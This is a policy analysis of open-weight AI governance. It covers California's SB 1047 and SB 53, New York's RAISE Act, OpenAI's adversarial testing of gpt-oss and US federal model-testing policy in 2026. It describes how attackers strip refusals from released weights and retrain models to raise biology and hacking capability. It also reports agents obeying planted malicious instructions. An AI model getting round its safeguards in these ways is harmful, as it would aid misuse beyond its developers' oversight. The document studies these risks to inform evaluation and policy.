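### Three developers under the two California texts

Three imaginary developers show the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53. The costs assume Clark's estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP.

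A university that publishes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has no duties under either text, because the model is at 1% of the compute threshold in both. The university can publish the weights, code and data without telling anyone.

SB 1047 contained no general exemption for universities. Its definition of a "person" covered nongovernmental organizations, so a private university that trained a large enough model would have had the same duties as a company. A public university might have argued that the bill did not apply to it. Almost no university could afford a training run costing more than $100 million.

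A start-up that spends $2 million on computing power to fine-tune an open frontier model gets about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under SB 1047, it would have had no duties because it spent less than $10 million. At these prices, it would have needed to spend about $21 million to reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and become responsible for a new covered model. Until then, any duties would have stayed with the original developer, subject to the gap for cheap fine-tuning.

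Under SB 53, a start-up that modifies another developer's model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP itself. If it accidentally weakens the model's safeguards, it does not have to report this, and the original developer may never find out. The EU's rule for modifiers has a similar weakness.

If a large company spent $210 million training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and planned to publish its weights, SB 1047 would have covered the model. The company would have had to write its safety protocol before training, test the model with modifications an attacker might make, and keep the weights private if releasing them posed an unreasonable risk. If compute prices fell below about $33 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the same training run would have cost less than the bill's $100 million threshold, and the bill would not have covered it.

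Under SB 53, a company with more than $500 million in revenue must publish its framework and a transparency report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It can then publish the model's weights even if the results of those assessments are alarming, as long as doing so is consistent with its framework and it describes the results honestly.

The revenue test could also put some well-funded developers in the lighter tier. A young company might raise $1 billion and spend $210 million of it on training before it has any customers. SB 1047 would have applied to it in full because of the training cost. Under SB 53, it would have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. A company that gives its models away is more likely to fall into the lighter tier this way than one that sells access.

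### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Much like SB 1047, it barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that it set broad duties for large models without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

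Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments removed the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the law now closely follows California's SB 53, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Both laws put the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million.

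| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
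| Highest penalty for a first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $1 million |

New York is stricter than California in some respects. It requires large developers to describe their safety measures in detail, while California requires only a description of their approach. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write more rules, so the state could respond to a new kind of release without passing another law. The developers fund the office that supervises them.

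New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, whatever the size of the model, while California relies on its high compute threshold to exclude them. The New York exemption makes no practical difference for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. It could matter if several universities pooled resources to train an open model above the threshold, because they would not have to publish the safety information that a company would.

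New York has no general exemption for open weights, but under Hochul's agreement with lawmakers, a developer reporting an incident that involves a model modified by an unrelated third party may explain the limits of what it knows. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces this part of her signing memorandum. The provision is a sensible answer to the Chamber of Commerce's complaint, since the developer reports what it can without having to investigate a third party's computer. However, the state may learn very little about the incidents that are hardest to contain.

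### Audits in Illinois and two more California bills

SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend mostly on what developers report about themselves. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits from 2028.

Under SB 1047, auditors would have had access to unredacted documents, assessed the developer's internal controls and listed any violations. The developer would have published a redacted report, and auditors who lied could have faced penalties. The audit would have tested whether the developer kept its promises, which is hard to judge from a published framework alone.

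An annual audit is less useful for deciding whether to publish a particular model. If the auditor visits in March and the company releases weights in June, the auditor may not discover until nine months later that the company skipped a test. That finding could improve the next release, but the company could not take back the weights it had already published. An audit of an open developer would do more good if the auditor reviewed the planned release before the company decided whether to go ahead.

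Two other California bills concern AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a safe harbour, which protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. State-approved private bodies would certify developers, who could use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and damage. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

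Certification suits closed models better than open ones. The developer of a closed model can keep running the version that the certifier examined. With open weights, the certificate covers only the original file, and people may be using thousands of altered versions. A safe harbour for open developers would have to specify whether certification had included tests of fine-tuned copies. If those tests were not included, the safe harbour could protect a developer from liability for a risk that the certifier did not examine.

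### Effects on publication so far

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and it is still unclear whether the law has changed what developers publish. New York's law does not apply until 2027, so companies can at most be preparing for it.

Any effect of SB 53 on open-weight releases would be hard to detect because there are few, if any, earlier releases to compare with. In January 2025, the Commerce Department knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the law's threshold. If a company has since decided against releasing one because of SB 53, the public may never hear about it. Open models well below the threshold, such as Kimi K2.5, reveal little about the law's effect because it does not cover them.

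Effects on other kinds of disclosure should be easier to see. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's December 2025 scores provide a rough baseline because they date from the month before SB 53 took effect. If companies now disclose more about their risk assessments, the law may be part of the reason. More disclosure about training data would be weaker evidence of SB 53's effect, because another California law required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their data by the day SB 53 took effect, according to the text of the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

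## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing a model before its weights are published

The American state laws require large developers to describe their risk assessments but leave the testing to them. In August 2025, before any of those laws took effect, OpenAI gave a detailed public example of how to test an open-weight model. It was about to release gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open language models in about five years. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, fits in a file of about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single data-centre chip.

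In July, OpenAI postponed the release to run more safety tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company wanted to answer first: whether a hostile expert could retrain the model until it crossed its own threshold for dangerous capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both and published the weights on 5 August.

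### Why testing the shipped version is not enough

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of its tests, points out that this measures only the released version, and an attacker can retrain the model before using it.

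One of OpenAI's own tests consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored roughly zero because it refused to answer, but after hostile retraining it scored higher than the experts. Someone who tested only the released version would have mistaken refusals for a lack of knowledge.

People removed the refusals from gpt-oss once they had the weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, counts hundreds of versions of the model without its safeguards.

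### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI modified the model as an attacker might. It made a version that almost never refused requests, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. It trained the biology version to search the web and also trained it on specialist material. It trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

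The imagined attacker had technical skill, good infrastructure, relevant data and at least $1 million for computing, but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The budget was generous, since $1 million is almost a quarter of the estimated cost of training gpt-oss-120b (2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour). OpenAI also used its best in-house training methods, which most attackers do not have.

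OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of capability and calls the threshold for serious concern "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI did not try to enhance another of these capabilities, the ability to improve AI systems, because gpt-oss was far below the threshold and further training seemed unlikely to change that.

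Among closed models, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with its own o3, which it had judged to be below High in both biology and hacking. For biology, it also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against human experts | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | Lower | Higher | About the same |
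| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | About the same | Higher than most | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Lower than the best fifth | Higher |
| Professional hacking puzzles | 3 points lower | Not measured | Not measured |
| Simulated network attacks without hints | Both scored 0% | Not measured | Not measured |

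The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

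These results soon became outdated because developers were already working on the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 got about halfway through AISI's simulated network attack. A test result for one open model is weak evidence of what the next one will do, even if the next one is no larger.

### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit), and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received a draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had an hour to question its authors. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

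Some of these improved the tests. For example, an early version of the test on published lab protocols had overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. SecureBio also ran its own tests of gpt-oss. In its automated tests, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Across a wider set of tasks, SecureBio found it less reliable than o3.

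However, the reviewers had little power. METR (2025) says its recommendations had to concern the tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk and take no more than 14 business days to carry out. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

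METR also asked for clear criteria for what counted as High. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. METR could therefore check how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but not whether the result was below the threshold.

The comparison model, o3, was itself close to High in biology. According to METR, it had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, so the fourth, a test on published protocols, was especially important. One recommendation was to drop that test from the criteria because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

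### OpenAI's reasoning

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High. OpenAI then had to show that the release would add little to what open models could already do, which is an argument from marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes marginal risk as a widely agreed way to judge openness.

The baseline for that argument changed while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Other companies then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI concluded that these models were advanced enough that gpt-oss would not be a significant step forward. This reasoning is sound up to a point, since an attacker could already download Kimi K2. But it also means that a developer can make a release look safer by waiting for a competitor to release a comparable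 model first.

OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same hostile retraining as gpt-oss, so it compared the worst case for gpt-oss with their ordinary performance. This comparison was cautious because it would tend to exaggerate the risk that gpt-oss added.

The larger problem is that small increases add up over several releases. Suppose five developers in turn publish models, each scoring four points higher than the last, which is about the gap SecureBio measured between gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1. Each developer can say that its model adds little, yet together they have raised the scores of open models by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

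An absolute limit such as High would stop this process only if developers kept to it even after a competitor had passed it. OpenAI set the limit, kept part of it secret, judged its own model against it and made the final decision. It could also change the limit later. A public authority could not have relied on this limit to compare gpt-oss with another company's model.

OpenAI also used the same limit for open and closed models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and so is arguing for stricter limits on its own products.

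The worst-case estimate was also only a minimum. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data for some skills and used fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might do better, especially as methods improve. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canadian legislators in 2026 that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang (2026) quotes him in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* to argue for more precise assumptions about attackers.

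On the published evidence, the release was defensible. The case was stronger for hacking, where the model failed every simulated attack, than for biology, where it performed almost as well as a model that was itself near the limit. The argument that a release adds little to existing open models would be a weaker justification today. The Next Web reported in 2026 that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, had found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in both hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's risky tasks. A developer who uses GLM-5.2 as a baseline can publish a much more capable model than gpt-oss and still claim that it adds little.

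### How other developers test open models

Few developers followed OpenAI's example. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

A broader review found the same neglect. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argued that developers mostly use evaluation practices designed for closed models. They proposed four practices, PE1 to PE4, that account for the particular risks of open weights, and then reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices, and most met none.

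Tse and colleagues describe more fully what such an evaluation could involve. They recommend that testers modify the model as an attacker might and compare the result with both open and closed alternatives. They say auditors should have the weights themselves, because they cannot imitate an attacker's changes through an ordinary online service. Developers should also repeat the affected tests whenever they materially change the training or design.

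### Safeguards that last after release

Developers could worry less about hostile retraining if a model's safeguards still worked afterward, but most have made little progress toward this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records no tamper-resistant safeguards on the weights that Google, Meta and xAI had released.

One approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. A model that learns a dangerous fact and is then trained not to reveal it still contains the fact, and retraining can bring it out. If the fact was never in the training data, an attacker has to supply it and teach it to the model.

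O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by filtering text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. They then tried to teach the model the missing material through fine-tuning, and compared it with models whose safeguards were added only after the main training. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to this fine-tuning as the models with later safeguards. Tse and colleagues report that filtering did not make models worse at unrelated tasks.

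A tenfold improvement is large, but the starting point was weak, since researchers have undone many of the later safeguards with very little extra training. The result does not show that the filtered model could withstand an attacker with the million-dollar budget that OpenAI assumed.

*Deep Ignorance* also showed that a filtered model can still use dangerous material it was not trained on if someone supplies the material in a prompt or lets the model search for it. Filtering therefore protects best against attackers who do not know where to find the material. OpenAI's hostile version of gpt-oss could search the web, so a test of a filtered model should also include web access.

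OpenAI had filtered the training data for gpt-oss too, removing some hazardous biosecurity material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To see whether this had worked, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology. Halving a dataset may leave enough for the model to learn from, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove all the hazardous text.

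Developers still do not know exactly which texts give a model which abilities. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biological threats, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to write secure software. In some newer work, researchers try to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could hold back when it publishes the rest. Tse and colleagues say researchers have shown this only at small scale.

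Testers have reason to expect a better result when a developer has filtered its data, but they still need to run the test. The developer should be able to show that hostile retraining achieves less with its model than with comparable models.

### The dispute over common thresholds

Özcan and colleagues want common thresholds to replace each developer's private judgement. Under their plan, testers would assess what a model can do and whether society can currently cope with its release. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and in future some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. They expect these standards to begin as voluntary agreements and gradually become binding law.

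Tse and colleagues propose three zones:

- **Green.** The developer can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile modification.
- **Yellow.** The developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test it first, then offering it online and publishing the weights last.
- **Red.** The developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong here after its weights are public, other organizations have to limit the damage.

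The zones define what should follow from a test result, but it is hard to decide which zone a model belongs in. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement that also considers how well society can defend itself. This makes sense in principle, because a hacking tool does less damage where organizations fix their software quickly. But METR objected to a holistic standard at OpenAI because outsiders could not check it, and the same objection applies here.

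On the other side, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce with a less burdensome measure. It also argues that regulators should consider how confident they are in an estimate of harm, because keeping open models behind the frontier over speculative risks would force everyone to rent the best AI from a few companies, unable to inspect it or adapt it freely.

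Withholding weights also limits research. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* identifies eight broad ways researchers use AI models. Five require the weights, and two more usually do. Online access for selected researchers would not replace the weights for these uses.

AI Frontiers also points out that others besides developers can provide defences. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and security firms can repair software. This argument is persuasive where such controls work, but less so where people have to protect millions of separate computers, many of which nobody updates.

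The article claimed that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That no longer seems true for hacking, given GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox. The evidence on biology is weaker, because OpenAI's tests measured answers to questions, not what a novice could achieve in a laboratory.

AI Frontiers accepts that governments could, if necessary, require a third-party evaluation before release, with the results going to bodies such as AISI and CAISI and a written account of the developer's decision. Özcan and colleagues would need the same evaluation to apply their thresholds. If the results were unclear, AI Frontiers would allow the release, whereas Özcan and colleagues would want extra safeguards first. Because a release is permanent, there is a good case for a short delay to resolve a specific doubt, but a general worry about future models would not justify one.

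### What a public tester would need

A public tester would need the weights early enough for the results to affect the decision whether to publish them. AISI and CAISI had to test Kimi K3 while Moonshot hosted it, which limited which tests they could run. With the weights, they could have run the model on their own computers and modified it. The tester would also need to repeat the key tests if the developer changed the model before release.

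The tester should describe the attacker it has in mind before it begins. Zhang suggests specifying the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Without this description, one developer could test against a student with a laptop and another against a professional team, and both could report that their model had passed.

The tester should generally assume a strong attacker. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for people who could not do it themselves. METR noted that OpenAI's assumptions did not cover a related case, in which a well-funded biology company retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. A public tester could include that case.

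Modification tests also need a lot of computing power. To compare gpt-oss fairly with the three Chinese models, OpenAI would have had to retrain all four in two fields, requiring eight training runs instead of two. At an assumed $1 million per run, the cost would rise from $2 million to $8 million. A public tester could spread this cost by keeping the results as a baseline for the next model, so that each new release would need only two more runs. It would also need staff who know how to train models, or a rule requiring developers to help.

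The tester would need secure facilities because it would be making a more dangerous model than the one it received. The weights, a 65-gigabyte file, would fit on an ordinary memory stick. The tester would have to keep the modified weights on isolated computers, limit who could access them and delete them when it no longer needed them.

Finally, the tester would need a deadline and a threshold it had published in advance. Two weeks is probably too short for a full test, since OpenAI allowed 14 business days just to carry out the reviewers' recommendations. An open-ended review would let officials block a release by doing nothing. The law would have to specify whether a developer could go ahead if the tester missed the deadline, and allow one short extension if the first results were alarming.

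AISI and CAISI already have some of the necessary skills, but they had no power to delay Kimi K3. The American government's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

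## US federal policy: government testing that leaves out open models

The United States has a public body that can test open-weight models, but in 2026 the White House built its testing programme around closed ones. According to press reports from August, developers who publish their weights do not have to take part. In 2024, federal officials had advised the government to monitor open models closely and be ready to restrict them if the evidence justified it.

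### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report how they protected the weights and what they found when they tested the model for dangerous abilities. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

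The duty covered both open and closed models. It gave officials information but no power to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

### NTIA's advice to monitor open weights

Biden's order also asked for advice on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency considered restricting the weights, monitoring them, or simply promoting openness. Based on its assessment of marginal risk, it recommended monitoring because the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule out a need for them later.

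NTIA described monitoring as a cycle in which the government would first collect evidence by doing its own research on dangerous capabilities, supporting outside research and tracking indicators for particular risks. It would then evaluate the evidence against thresholds chosen for those indicators. If an indicator crossed a threshold, the government could limit access to a class of models or reduce the risk in some other way.

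Officials could, for example, choose success in a simulated network attack as an indicator and decide in advance which score should prompt action. If a closed model reached that score in April, and open models trailed by the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking, officials could expect an open model to reach it between August and November and would have to choose a response before then.

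### What outlasted the order

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. His administration also cancelled the requirement to share safety test results with the government, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Biden's order had prompted NTIA's report, which had no legal force and so contained nothing to revoke.

The new administration agreed with NTIA about leaving weights unrestricted and went further in promoting open models. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, left the choice between an open and a closed release to the developer. It argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It proposed making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to obtain, and told NTIA to help small businesses adopt open models.

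The plan also kept part of the monitoring. It assigned CAISI, which had begun under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for national security risks. CAISI would also test Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's open-weight models, which found that software agents built on one of them were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their work as agents built on leading US models. DeepSeek had already released the weights, so the result could warn users but could not affect the release.

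### CAISI's budget and powers

CAISI tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It cannot require a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Once a developer has published weights, CAISI can download them like anybody else.

The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a November 2026 Associated Press story in La Nación. If hostile retraining costs $1 million per run, as OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, and each model needs one run for biology and one for hacking, thoroughly testing five open models would use the whole annual budget.

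CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute has since run it on an acting basis. Gizmodo, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said a White House directive in June had "defanged" the centre. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's preferred term for AI.

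The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Publication matters more for open models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model can act on a confidential test result by changing its service, but a hospital or software company running downloaded weights has to make its own changes and needs to see the result to do so.

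Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or deference to the industry could alter the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carries the same story, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

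### From Mythos Preview to the June order

The administration's interest in testing grew after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic shared the model with about 50 organizations so they could fix their software. When Anthropic proposed adding another 70, the White House objected on national security grounds and questioned whether the company had enough computing power to serve all of them and the government.

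In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models used by federal, state and local governments. The next day, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier opposition to guardrails.

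Trump called off the signing of a first executive order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order he signed on 2 June asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but did not require them to. Officials had until 1 August to decide how the testing would work.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic seek a licence before giving foreigners access to Mythos and Fable. This gave companies a reason to cooperate with a voluntary programme. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026) reports that industry executives thought it was risky to skip the review, especially if safety concerns emerged afterwards.

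### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July, while officials were still writing the framework. AISI and CAISI published their test of its hacking ability four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. They had no power over the company, but they produced the kind of early evidence that NTIA recommended.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips and improperly distilling US models to build Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story, also reports that the model's release made investors doubt that the American lead in AI would last.

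If the accusation of distillation is correct, officials who test only closed models could be satisfied with an American model's safeguards, and some of its abilities could then reappear in a Chinese model that anyone can alter. Tests of the American model would not show how the Chinese one behaves.

### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, and went through the details with staff from leading AI companies the next day. Three people told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the details and that only participating companies would see them (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The evidence that the framework exempts open models therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters about private conversations.

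Ramkumar's sources said that the programme covered only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that US companies' open models were exempt. Three people gave POLITICO a similar account (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Bloomberg's sources said that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested either. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported, citing the American press, that an exempt model might be reviewed later if its abilities increased sharply (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026).

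| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Companies may offer the government access up to 30 days before release | The executive order of 2 June |
| Officials finished the framework by 1 August | The White House |
| OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review | Sam Altman |
| Only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities are covered | Unnamed people, in Ramkumar |
| Open-weight models are exempt | Unnamed people, in Ramkumar, Dahlkamp and colleagues and The Straits Times |
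| An exempt model could lose its exemption | Unnamed people, in Xinhua |

These reports agree, so the exemption is fairly certain, though the reporters may have shared some sources. Its exact terms are much less certain. Ramkumar's sources expected the government and the companies to disagree about what "state-of-the-art" meant. A start-up planning an open release cannot find out how capable its model must be before the government would want to see it.

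The framework was still unpublished in the second week of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish test results or disclose that a test took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House in a letter to release the text. The White House does not appear to have done so by early December, and there have been no reports that it changed the exemption.

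The administration moved further towards leaving safety to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls, outside audits and other safety measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts this approach, which the president called "self-policing", with the June order. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, but the developer of an open model can monitor it only during training and on its own service.

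In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report could revisit the exemption.

### The July letter and Anthropic's refusal

By July 2026, some officials in Washington were considering restrictions on open-weight models. That month, the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* defended open models as a matter of national interest. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has also argued that they help AI develop in the long term and strengthen its security. Hugging Face's response to an attack on its systems in July gave some support to his point about security.

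Anthropic refused to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, so The Straits Times describes the exemption for open models as a setback for him. The case for treating them equally is the same as for the EU's systemic-risk rules, which apply to both. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in having open models reviewed, because it sells access to closed models and competes with cheap open ones, though the reviews it wants would cover its own models too.

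The two positions are closer than the refusal suggests, because someone can oppose a ban on open weights and still want the government to test the most capable open models. The disagreement is mainly about what would follow a bad test result. Under the June programme, officials can only report what they find, so a developer could still publish its model after testing. But supporters of open models have reason to fear that a later government would turn the test into a licensing requirement.

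### Officials' reasons and the critics' reply

The administration has not published its reasons for the exemption. The closest it has come is a speech by Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, at a security conference in Las Vegas. He said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play and that the administration wanted to support American open-source models. He also thought that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. That objection explains why the programme is voluntary and flexible, but not why it exempts open models, since a voluntary test that included them would be just as flexible.

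Dahlkamp and colleagues point to a better reason for the omission: open models did not yet match the top US ones. Given its small budget, CAISI can reasonably start with the models most likely to have new abilities. Officials also have little influence over Chinese developers. If American developers of open models waited up to 30 days for a test and their Chinese competitors did not, customers might turn to the untested models. For a developer four months behind the leading models, a month's delay would widen the gap by a quarter.

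But if open models are less capable, the exemption is hardly needed, because a programme limited to state-of-the-art abilities would leave most of them out anyway. The exemption matters when an open model reaches the state of the art, which is when a test would be most useful. Ramkumar's report calls the exemption a gap. Mark MacCarthy argued more directly for applying the government's risk review to open weights.

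Removing the exemption would not be enough, because "state-of-the-art" is a relative standard that rises with each new closed model. If an open model in September can do what Mythos Preview could do in April, it may not count as state-of-the-art, even though Anthropic thought those abilities too dangerous for general release and anyone could now use them without supervision. To cover such a model, the programme would also need a fixed threshold, like the ones in NTIA's cycle.

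The framework's secrecy has also drawn criticism, and Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that one critic found it "baffling". According to the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, the companies allowed to see the framework's details include Meta and Nvidia. Both have published model weights, so two large open developers can read the terms of an exemption that smaller ones know about only from press reports.

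### Does the exemption protect research?

Most open research would fall outside the testing programme even without the exemption. The programme covers finished models with exceptional hacking abilities, so it does not affect papers, training code, safety methods or the small models that universities usually build. A chemistry department that publishes a model for predicting reactions, for example, would have nothing to submit.

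The exemption helps researchers who use the largest open models, because they receive the weights without waiting for the government. Developers such as Nvidia can plan a release without worrying that officials will find something alarming and ask for a delay. The exemption may also reassure investors. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some American open-weight developers have had difficulty raising money. A short test with a firm deadline would preserve most of these benefits.

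The exemption deprives the country of advance notice of what open models can do. If a test shows a month before release that an open model can break into a common type of server, the makers of that server can start repairing it. CAISI can still test the model after release, but attackers will also have it by then. The exemption did not create the risk from open models, and no American testing programme could have kept Kimi K3 off the internet.

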